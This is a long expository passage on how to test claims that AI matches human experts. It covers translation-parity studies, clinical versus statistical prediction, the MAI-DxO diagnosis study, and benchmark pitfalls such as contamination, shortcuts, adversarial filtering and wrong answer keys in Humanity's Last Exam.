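The most damaging result for the parity claim came from Microsoft's own ratings. Toral and colleagues reanalysed only the ratings for translations of texts originally written in Chinese and found that the human translation was significantly better, even though crowd workers had rated single sentences.

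The human side of the comparison had problems too. For *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues brought the two groups together and commissioned a second professional translation, heavily edited to make the English fluent. The editing made it somewhat less accurate. When professional raters compared the two human versions of whole articles, they judged Microsoft's human translation more accurate 64% of the time and the new one 27%. The machine's accuracy was not significantly worse than the new version's. Whether the machine matched human accuracy could therefore depend on which professional translation it was compared with.

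A bilingual researcher then checked 150 sentences in context without knowing who or what had translated them. The researcher found at least one error in 81 sentences of the first human translation, 103 of the second and 118 of the machine translation.

These studies used few raters, one language pair and only news. But a similar reversal occurred at WMT on a larger scale. In 2018, an English-to-Czech system beat the human translation. In 2019, after WMT switched to texts originally written in English and gave raters the surrounding document, the human translation beat the same system.

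### Why automatic scores could not settle it

The usual automatic score at the time was BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one, called the reference. It calculates the fraction of single words in the translation that also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. Calling these fractions p₁ to p₄,

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where B is a penalty for translations that are too short. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

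BLEU gives a good translation a lower score for using different words from the reference. Two professionals translated an article about the history of the sweet potato. One wrote that there were three "channels" for its introduction, and the other that there were three "theories" about it. Each translation would lose points if the other were the reference. BLEU also treats the reference as perfect, so it can't show that a machine translation is better.

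In Microsoft's data, the choice of reference translation reversed the ranking of two systems. Google Translate scored 17.7 and Microsoft's best system 20.7 against the newly commissioned translation, but they scored 47.0 and 29.9 against one that people had made by correcting Google's output. Human raters clearly preferred Microsoft's translations.

Newer metrics use neural networks trained to predict human ratings. They recognise different wordings of the same meaning, but developers can train systems to score well on them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system whose developers had used such metrics as a training signal, came first in the automatic ranking for nearly every language pair. Human raters placed it considerably lower. For English to Japanese, it tied for roughly eighth to twelfth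 place.

### How professionals annotate errors

Many evaluations now ask people to mark the errors in a translation before it is scored. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators highlight each error, classify it (as a mistranslation or a grammatical mistake, for example) and rate it minor or major. A formula then adds up the penalties, so if a minor error loses 1 point and a major one loses 5, a passage with two minor errors and one major error scores −7. In the cheaper Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark minor and major errors without classifying them, then score the passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make the score depend less on a general impression.

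Even so, raters miss many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's annotations with those from a more careful procedure. The careful annotators found 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, but WMT's raters had marked only 21% of the errors that the careful annotators found. If raters overlook most errors, a good translation and a mediocre one can get similar scores, which makes parity easier to reach.

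Software is not yet a substitute for people at locating translation errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites results from WMT's 2025 evaluation in which the best automatic annotators had F1 scores of 9–13%, against 47% for people. An F1 score is high only when an annotator finds most of the errors and marks little else.

### Where parity holds

WMT's 2025 evaluation applied two of the lessons from 2018 by using original source texts and showing raters whole documents or long extracts. It compared systems with human translations for 15 language pairs. The human translation was in the top group for six pairs, and at least one system beat it in the other nine.

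| Translation | Best system | Human | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 | Professional translators |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 | Professional translators |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 | Professional translators or linguists |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | −4.4 | −3.5 | Professional translators |
| English to Korean (MQM) | −2.5 | −1.9 | Professional translators |
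| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 | Professional translators or linguists |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 | Selected crowd workers |
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 | Selected crowd workers |
| English to Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.3 | Selected crowd workers |
| English to Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 | Selected crowd workers |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 | Selected crowd workers |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 | Selected crowd workers |
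| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.9 | 90.1 | Linguists, researchers and students |
| English to Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 | Linguists, researchers and students |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 | Linguists, researchers and students |

Korean was a tie. The last column suggests that results still depend on who does the rating. The human translation finished in the top group for five of the six language pairs rated by professional translators or linguists, but for only one of the nine rated by others. The languages and the quality of the human translations also differed, so the raters may not be the cause, but the pattern matches what Toral and colleagues found.

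The best evidence that machines match or beat ordinary professional work is therefore for English to Chinese, and the evidence for Korean is nearly as strong. The results for Russian, Ukrainian, Czech, Serbian and German suggest the same, but professionals should repeat them. People were still ahead in 2025 for Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, and for Japanese to Chinese, although newer models may have closed some of these gaps. The comparison is only with ordinary professional work because, as Kocmi and colleagues note, WMT's human translations do not necessarily get the editing that a published book or a sworn legal translation would.

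Machine translation quality varies among languages with little available text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human translation into Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, but its output in Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, was largely unusable. Systems asked for Maasai often produced Swahili, an unrelated language. The narrow machine win in Maasai is not useful evidence about parity, because the human translation also scored below 10 out of 100 and the raters hardly agreed with each other. Quality also varies by dialect. In *AlexandriaX 2026* (2026), a competition in translating between varieties of Arabic, one team's system scored 39.8 on a form of BLEU when translating into Syrian Arabic and 17.7 into Mauritanian Arabic. Neither score includes a comparison with a human translator.

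The 2026 evaluation was larger but is less suitable for testing parity. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that raters in the evaluation marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems. WMT (2026) planned for raters to compare several translations at once, which should make differences between systems easier to see. But according to WMT's description of a related task, the references were machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected, so they cannot serve as an independent sample of human translation.

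Speech was the hardest type of text for the best systems in 2025, probably because they often worked from automatic transcripts with mistakes. Fiction got the highest scores. For English to Chinese, for example, it scored 98.3, against 83.7 for speech. The fiction scores seem to refute Bar-Hillel's view of literature. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, Bar-Hillel (1954) wrote that a good translation of a novel takes imagination, creative ability and knowledge of the author's life and culture, and Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up all hope of a machine translating one acceptably.

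The fiction scores do not settle that claim. The English source was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and WMT had selected the speech and news texts for difficulty but not the fiction. Counting errors also gives a high score to a translation that is correct but dull. For part of the Serbian evaluation, an annotator therefore marked both errors and "rewards", which were passages that departed from the English wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. A test of whether AI matches human literary translators would need to credit such passages and use books that were hard for human translators.

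## Expert judgement in medicine and prediction

When a psychiatrist predicts that a prisoner will break parole, later events show whether the prediction was right, whereas the quality of a translation is a matter of judgement. By the 1920s researchers were using such outcomes to compare experts with simple formulas, and the experts were rarely more accurate.

### Clinicians against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed these comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces them back to a 1928 study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each person, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also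 made predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

A 1943 study compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year students' grades with those of an equation. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both, plus a personality inventory, several more tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. The equation predicted men's grades significantly better than the counsellors did, and women's grades about equally well.

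Meehl found about 20 studies that compared a formula with clinicians. By Grove and Meehl's later count, the formula did at least as well in every one.

A formula can beat an expert even if it uses the expert's own cues and gives them the expert's own weights. Suppose a psychiatrist rates each patient's chance of recovery from a few cues, but weighs them a little differently from day to day. Each rating J is then the sum of M, the rating that the psychiatrist's usual weights would give, and E, that day's deviation. If E is unrelated to M and to the actual outcome Y, then

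corr(J, Y) = corr(M, Y) × SD(M) / SD(J)

where SD is the standard deviation. The ratings vary more than M does, so the last fraction is below 1. If the deviations make up 36% of the variance in the ratings, the fraction is √0.64 = 0.8. A formula that applied the usual weights every time and correlated 0.50 with recovery would then beat the psychiatrist, whose ratings would correlate only 0.40. Weights fitted to past outcomes can do better still.

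Removing E helps if it is noise, but hurts if it reflects some insight into the particular patient. Clinicians generally believed they had such insight. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which describes their reaction to Meehl's book as "hostility and disbelief".

### What 136 studies found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies that had accumulated since the 1920s. It included any English-language study of health or human behaviour that compared human predictions with those of a mechanical procedure. The procedures ranged from a cut-off on one variable to early artificial intelligence. Clinicians and procedures had to predict the same cases, because clinicians who can skip the hard ones look better than they are. The procedure could not have any information that the clinicians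 lacked, but the clinicians could have more, and in most studies they did.

This left 136 studies with 617 comparisons. Grove and colleagues took the median difference within each study and counted one side as more accurate if that difference was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies.

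Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians do better, but the eight studies that favored clinicians had no field or profession in common. Experience and years of training also made almost no difference.

The formulas' lead over clinicians was modest. Nearly half of the 136 studies were ties, and *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* puts the average lead at only 0.12 standard deviations. Meehl was also a party to the dispute. But clinicians won only 8 of the studies, even though extra information gave them an advantage in most of them. This is strong evidence against the idea that expert judgement contains much useful insight that formulas miss.

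### The professor's broken leg

Some clinicians objected that they used both judgement and formulas, and that the two complement each other. Grove and Meehl agreed that this is true in research, where an idea can come from a case study or from a statistical table. But a clinician who has to combine a given set of facts into a prediction about one patient can follow only one method if the two disagree.

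Meehl himself raised a better objection. Suppose a formula that uses facts such as a professor's age and academic field gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs, because hardly anyone in the data had one, but a sensible person would ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

The objection is sound, but it justifies fewer exceptions than clinicians tend to make. A broken leg is easy to verify, and its effect on an evening out is obvious. A clinician more often has only an impression that a patient is unlike the others. For yes-or-no predictions, overruling the formula improves accuracy only if the formula would have been wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. If the formula is wrong 30% of the time overall, the clinician has to find a group of cases in which it is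 wrong more than 50% of the time.

In the 136 studies, clinicians with extra information could have used it to spot broken legs, but it seldom made them more accurate than the statistical predictions. A recent trial of treatment for self-injury tested this more directly. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* reports that a statistical model was right 67% of the time about whether patients would stop injuring themselves, and their therapists were right 63% of the time. The difference was not significant. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model did not improve its accuracy (65%). If the therapists had known something important that the model missed, the combination should have been more accurate, although a trial with about 130 patients could easily miss a small improvement.

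People resisted Meehl's conclusion largely because they assumed that experts draw on something no formula could capture, much as Dreyfus had assumed about chess players. Everyday practice did little to correct this assumption. According to *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, many practitioners do not feel that their decisions are worse than they could be.

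A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia contradicted the assumption by showing that a formula could use psychiatrists' impressions once someone had recorded them as numbers. The formula added up 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, including some highly subjective impressions of personality. Among patients who recovered fully, it predicted the outcome correctly for 90%, while the psychiatrists did so for 52%. Among those who did not improve at all, the formula was correct for 85% and the psychiatrists for 49%.

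Meehl distinguished between gathering information and combining it, and Grove and Lloyd call this distinction crucial in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*. The formulas had beaten people only at combining information. People still chose the cues, examined the patients and decided what to ask next, so a sceptic could accept all 136 studies and still argue that no machine would conduct an investigation as well as a doctor.

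### A system that chooses its own questions

Microsoft tested part of this narrower claim in a study that *Science* published on 22 October 2026. Its system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has to work out which information to ask for. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier preprint on the same system, explain the procedure:

1. The system or the physician gets two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around one tonsil.
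2. They can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper, which has the full case file, answers only what they ask. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results.
4. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5, meaning that treatment would be largely the same, counts as correct.

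Physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the second model on only five. In four of those, the model had graded too strictly.

MAI-DxO is a scaffold that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another picks tests that would distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks that the requests are valid.

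The scaffold helped in the case of a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Without it, OpenAI's model o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the scaffold, o3 considered poisons available in a hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, and the correct diagnosis cost $795. Rather like the broken leg, this was a rare fact that settled the matter, and o3 found it by asking.

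IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the main results from *Science*.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 more typical emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The tests that MAI-DxO ordered would also have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

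Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 got 78.9% of the hard cases right with only a short prompt, at an estimated $8,400 per case. The scaffold added about four points and saved about $3,000 per case. It helped some other models much more. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that the scaffold raised GPT-5.5's score on the hard cases from 72% to almost 87%, but the model scored about 85% on the emergency cases with or without it.

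### The physicians' conditions

The physicians did much worse in the 2025 preprint. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalists in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, and gave them the 56 most recent of the hard cases. The physicians averaged 19.9% correct, and the best got 41%. The researchers had told them to avoid search engines, language models and other outside sources, mainly because the published cases are online. The precaution was sensible, but it made the physicians rely on memory, which they would not do at work.

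For the *Science* study, Microsoft let the physicians, who scored 36.1%, use reference materials. MAI-DxO's lead on the hard cases fell from about 60 percentage points to 47. The reference materials may not explain the whole drop, because the later comparison also seems to have covered all 304 cases.

The physicians still worked alone and were still generalists. Hospitals usually send cases this hard to specialists or a team, and Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether such a system is more fairly compared with one physician or a hospital team. On the hard cases, the study refutes the claim that AI cannot match a generalist working alone with reference books, but it didn't compare MAI-DxO with the people who would normally handle those cases. This objection is weaker for the emergency cases, because generalists see many patients like these. MAI-DxO led by 33 points there.

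### What the simulation leaves out

A patient may be confused, embarrassed or silent about the most important symptom, whereas the gatekeeper answers clear questions in clinical language. More importantly, a human doctor had already examined and listened to the patient, recognised the swelling beside the tonsil and decided to record it. The study therefore shows that a machine can choose which information to request, but not that it can get that information from a sick person.

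If the system or a physician orders a test that the hospital never ran, the gatekeeper invents a result consistent with the rest of the file. Nori and colleagues introduced this because people could infer from the reply "not available" that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who checked 508 replies, some real and some invented, questioned eight and found none that revealed the diagnosis. But an invented result can only agree with the case as the hospital understood it, so it can't reveal a second illness that the hospital missed.

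The choice of patients also matters. None of the journal's cases involved a healthy person or a trivial complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds diseases that aren't there. The emergency cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, which covers one Boston hospital from 2011 to 2019, according to PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV-ED Demo* (2023). Microsoft selected only patients whom the hospital had admitted and who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. Neither set of cases tests the ability to decide who can safely go home, which is a large part of emergency medicine.

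Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, found a smaller gap. An OpenAI model that read emergency patients' records gave the correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). That model also worked from text alone, without the images, sounds and body language that clinicians use, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

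Researchers have begun testing medical AI with actual patients. Inc. Russia reports that Google and Beth Israel tried a system called AMIE in real urgent-care visits while physicians watched live, and published the study in *The Lancet* in October 2026. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston where consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care.

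### Scoring against outcomes or against experts

Meehl's formulas could beat experts only because researchers scored both against actual outcomes. If they had scored the parole formula by how often it agreed with the three psychiatrists, the psychiatrists would have been right by definition.

A test that uses an expert's answers as its key cannot show that a system is better than the expert, because it marks the system wrong whenever the system is right and the expert is wrong. Suppose an expert answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and a system answers 95% correctly, with unrelated errors. They agree when both are right (0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76) and when both are wrong (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01), so the system scores 77%. A perfect system would score 80%, and a copy of the expert, mistakes included, would score 100%.

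Tests of this kind still have uses. *ER-Reason* has 194 cases that two emergency physicians annotated, and measures how closely changes in a model's judgements follow the physicians' consensus. This comparison can show that a model reasons like a physician, but not that it reasons better than one. Evaluators can likewise score research proposals by reviewers' opinions or by how the research turns out.

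Diagnosis falls in between. Doctors wrote the answer key for MAI-DxO's cases at the end of the investigation, using test results that nobody had at the start. A system can therefore beat physicians who begin from the same few sentences, even though other physicians supplied the answers. But if the hospital's diagnosis was wrong, a system gets no credit for giving the correct one.

That may have happened fairly often in the emergency cases. According to Libnanews, clinicians reviewed 71 of the reference diagnoses and corrected 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed diagnoses are wrong as often, even a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82% on those cases. The 71 may not be typical, and some of the corrections may have been too small to affect a score. But GPT-5.5's 85% could be close to the noise ceiling, the highest score possible given the errors in the key. If so, testing a newer system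 on these cases can no longer show whether it is better.

Outcomes can mislead too, because earlier decisions affect which ones we see. Burgess could score predictions only for prisoners whom the parole board had released. Neither he nor the psychiatrists could find out how the others would have behaved if released, and a formula that works well for released prisoners may do badly for the rest.

Forecasts of public events avoid some of these problems. If the question is whether a government will fall by June, nobody knows the answer when the forecasters reply, so it can't be in a system's training data and no expert has to supply it. The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters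 can expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe.

A comparison between AI and expert forecasters also has to specify whether the AI is compared with one expert or many. Meehl compared formulas with individuals, but averaging several people's forecasts removes some of the inconsistency that made individuals less accurate than the formulas. If ten forecasters' errors were independent and equally large, the variance of their average error would be a tenth of one person's. In practice, forecasters read the same news and make some of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. A system could still be more accurate than a typical expert but less accurate than the average of ten.

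## Choosing and building the test tasks

Illinois prisons supplied the cases for Burgess's parole formula, so he did not have to invent tasks. Claims about AI usually concern broader skills, such as seeing or reasoning, for which no complete file of cases exists. Someone has to choose or write the tasks, and a poor choice can make a system look much more or less able than it is.

### From a claim to a set of items

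Suppose someone claims that no AI system will match qualified accountants at inheritance tax before 2029. "Inheritance tax" names a subject rather than a skill, so the test designer must first define the skill. One possible definition is the ability to work out what each heir owes from an estate's papers. The definition should also say what it excludes, such as negotiating with the tax office.

The next step is to split the skill into parts: identifying the heirs, valuing the property, choosing the exemptions that apply, doing the arithmetic, and noticing missing documents. Each part needs its own score, because an average can hide a failure. A system that gets 98% on four parts and 40% on the fifth averages 86%, but nobody should rely on it if the fifth part is noticing missing documents.

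Closed files from several accounting firms would be a better source of test cases than textbooks, which tend to leave out messy estates. The designer could group the files by the part of the skill that makes each one difficult, then draw cases at random from each group. Random drawing stops the designer from favouring cases that suit one side of the argument.

Finally, the designer writes down what would count as a pass before running any model. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the result can decide afterwards that the test covered the wrong part of the skill. The number of cases limits how precise the pass mark can be. If a system gets a share p of n cases right, the 95% margin of error is about

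1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

so a score of 70% on 200 cases has a margin of 6.4 points either way. If the pass mark is 74%, that result is neither a clear pass nor a clear failure. With 2,000 cases the margin shrinks to 2 points, and 70% is a failure. The rule should therefore say which results count as undecided.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the skill it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. These were two of the best-known benchmarks of the time, and many people treated high scores on them as progress towards general visual or language understanding. When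 DeBERTa beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

The title of "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" comes from a children's book about a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world but has arbitrary rooms, including one for carrots. Raji and colleagues found the benchmarks GLUE and ImageNet similarly arbitrary. GLUE's designers collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then eliminated some for practical reasons such as licensing. About 45% of ImageNet's photographs came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India, so a system could do well on ImageNet without being able to recognise an Indian wedding.

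Raji and colleagues concluded that no dataset can measure a general ability, and that benchmarks should test well-defined tasks in a stated context. A practical context also makes it possible to set a meaningful pass mark. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

The argument that no finite collection of tasks can represent a general ability goes a bit too far. A poll of 1,000 voters can represent a country if the pollsters draw names at random from a complete list. No complete list of tasks exists for "visual understanding", but the firms' files come close to one for inheritance tax. This difference is a good reason to narrow a claim before testing it. The same applies to sceptics' claims, because failure on an arbitrary set of tasks is as weak a guide to a general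 ability as success is.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a later review led from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that such weaknesses were common. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 language model benchmarks from the leading conferences of 2018 to 2024.

| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the skill | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
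| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Drew at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low percentages are small enough that this imprecision hardly matters. Most of the papers compared models without checking whether the differences could be due to chance. Many of the definitions also left room for disagreement, because nearly half concerned a skill whose meaning people dispute.

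Test designers often reuse exams written for people, which can leave gaps in what the test covers. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A good score therefore does not predict how a model will handle awkward numbers. Exams also tend to leave out skills that every human candidate has, since testing them would not separate the candidates, but a machine may lack those skills.

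A test can also require something unrelated to the skill. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which is itself difficult for some models. Similarly, o3 often typed its coloured grids in the wrong size. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting mistake doesn't count as a failure of the skill.

### Items the system has already seen

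Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. It can make a system look more capable than it is, because the system may recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers train models on much of the public web, so anyone who publishes a test should expect it to end up in later models' training data.

The most direct way to keep test items out of a system's training data is to keep them private. Another is to use items written after the system's training ended. *JFinBench* (2026), a test of Japanese financial knowledge, takes its questions from the latest professional certification exams. People check the items, because early versions listed numbered conditions from inside a question as answer options and included stray text such as "continued on the next page".

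OpenAI took a similar precaution with ExploitBench, a test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name got a perfect score. Because the model might have read about the older flaws during training, OpenAI also built a version of the test from material dating from June to August 2026.

A lower score on new items doesn't prove contamination, since the new items may be harder. An older model can serve as a control. Suppose a new model scores 80% on the old items and 65% on the new ones, while a model trained before anyone published either set scores 50% and 45%. The older model's drop suggests that the new items are about 5 points harder, so contamination could account for the other 10 points or so of the new model's drop. This is a rough estimate, because harder items may not lower both models' scores equally.

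If writing new items is too expensive, the designer can alter old ones, preferably by changing a number that affects the answer. Changing only the wording is a weak check, since a model may still match a paraphrase to the original. For example, if the estate in a published question is worth 80 million yen and the designer changes this to 95 million, a model that has memorised the question may give the old answer, which the designer will recognise.

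Systems that can search the web may also find the answers during the test, so the designer has to block sites that discuss the items and read the logs to see what the system looked up.

### Right answers without the skill

A shortcut is a way to answer test items correctly without the skill the test is meant to measure. It can work even on items that no model has seen. For example, if the correct option in a set of multiple-choice tax questions is usually the longest, because the question writer took care to make it exact, a system can do well by picking the longest option without reading the case.

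One way to find such shortcuts is to withhold the case and show only the options. The resulting score is called a blind baseline. With four options, guessing gives 25%. If the system gets 45%, and it either knows the answer from a shortcut or guesses, then the share k of questions with a shortcut satisfies

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.45

which gives k ≈ 0.27. The designer should rewrite those questions, or at least report the blind score beside the full one. A blind score of 25% does not rule out every shortcut, however, because some depend on a detail of the case, such as a word that appears only when an exemption applies.

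The designer can test whether a system relies on irrelevant features by changing them and seeing if its score falls. The answer to a tax question should stay the same if the designer renames the heirs, reorders the documents or replaces a telltale word with a synonym. Renumbering the colours in the grid puzzles would test for the same problem.

Such comparisons need to allow for ordinary slips. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 544 elementary questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96–98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get a whole group right consistently. Unrelated slips could explain much of this drop, since a model that gets each question right 97% of the time would get all four right 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time.

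In tests where a system carries out a task instead of answering a question, the grading software can contain the shortcut. A comment on *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes a 2025 study, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, which found that one benchmark, τ-bench, counted empty responses as successes. Another, SWE-Lancer, did not fully separate the systems from the answers, so systems could score 100% without solving any task. The study also found that changes to websites broke the grading in part of a test called OSWorld, which made systems look worse than they were. Two simple checks would catch many such faults. A program that does nothing should score zero, and a known correct solution should score 100%.

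### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Adversarial filtering means building a test by discarding the items that current models answer correctly. It keeps the test from being too easy to be useful, and it is a good way to find weaknesses. But the resulting low scores are poor evidence of a limit on what AI can do.

Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 items with probability 0.6 per attempt, and the designer runs it once on each item and keeps only the items it fails. About 400 items remain. The model scored zero on these when they were selected, but it would get about 60% right on a rerun, because it failed them by chance and they are no harder than the items removed.

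Real items vary in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller. Suppose the model solves half the items with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. About 50 of the easier items and 350 of the harder ones survive, and on a rerun the model gets 50 × 0.9 + 350 × 0.3 = 150 of the 400 right, or 37.5%. If p is the chance of solving an item, the expected rerun score is

average of p(1 − p) / average of (1 − p)

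where the averages cover all the original items. The rerun score is zero only if the model never solves any of the survivors.

Filtering also distorts comparisons between models. A second model with the same average ability as the first, but unrelated strengths, would score about 60% on those 400 items and look much better than the first.

The best-known test built this way is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, and one question asks how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird. A question went to human reviewers only if leading models had failed it (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity’s Last Exam*). The organisers recorded more than 70,000 attempts to write such questions, and the models failed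 about 13,000 of them.

When the same models took the finished test, they scored between 2.7% and 8%, so luck had played only a small part in their earlier failures, and most of the questions were too hard for them. But the test left out roughly four out of five of the experts' attempts because they had failed to stump the models. The scores at launch therefore could not show how models did on expert questions in general. If the models had been twice as good, the experts would have needed more attempts, but the scores could have been just as low. According to Scale Labs, which helped make the test, the organisers also removed questions that models could answer by searching the web. That suits a test of what models can do without looking things up, but it makes the questions even less typical of an expert's work.

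Designers still use this method. In November 2026 Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invited the public to submit everyday questions that "today's models still get wrong". This should find real weaknesses, but the share of submitted questions that models fail won't measure how often models fail everyday questions in general. To measure that, a designer could use the submissions to identify a type of question that models tend to get wrong, write new questions of that type, and keep all of them whether or not models fail.

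### Wrong answers in the key

Adversarial filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and a model gets 80% of the sound questions right and never gives the official answer to a faulty one. The filter keeps the 190 sound questions the model missed and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. If the model gets 90% of the sound questions right, the share rises to 34%.

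Human reviewers could have removed many of these, but HLE's reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, used one of its systems together with outside experts to examine the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the verdict on the remaining 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*).

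HLE's organisers, Phan and colleagues, then ran their own check and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers across the whole test, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. According to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, the second figure rose to 25% when the organisers relied on a single expert's verdict. So part of the dispute was about how much disagreement it takes to call an answer wrong. But even the organisers' figures are high for a test whose questions are supposed to have unambiguous answers.

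A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts examined each question, several models made eight attempts at it, and in-house experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some of the revised questions had correct answers and needed changes only to the accompanying explanation, which does not affect scores.

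One of the wrong answers concerned a technique in which a small language model drafts words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The official answer was "less than 1", because chips introduce small rounding differences. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, since the acceptance probability is min(1, P_target/P_draft) and the two probabilities are equal. The original answer may describe real hardware well enough, so the question could be considered ambiguous. Either way, a model that gave the standard theoretical answer lost the point.

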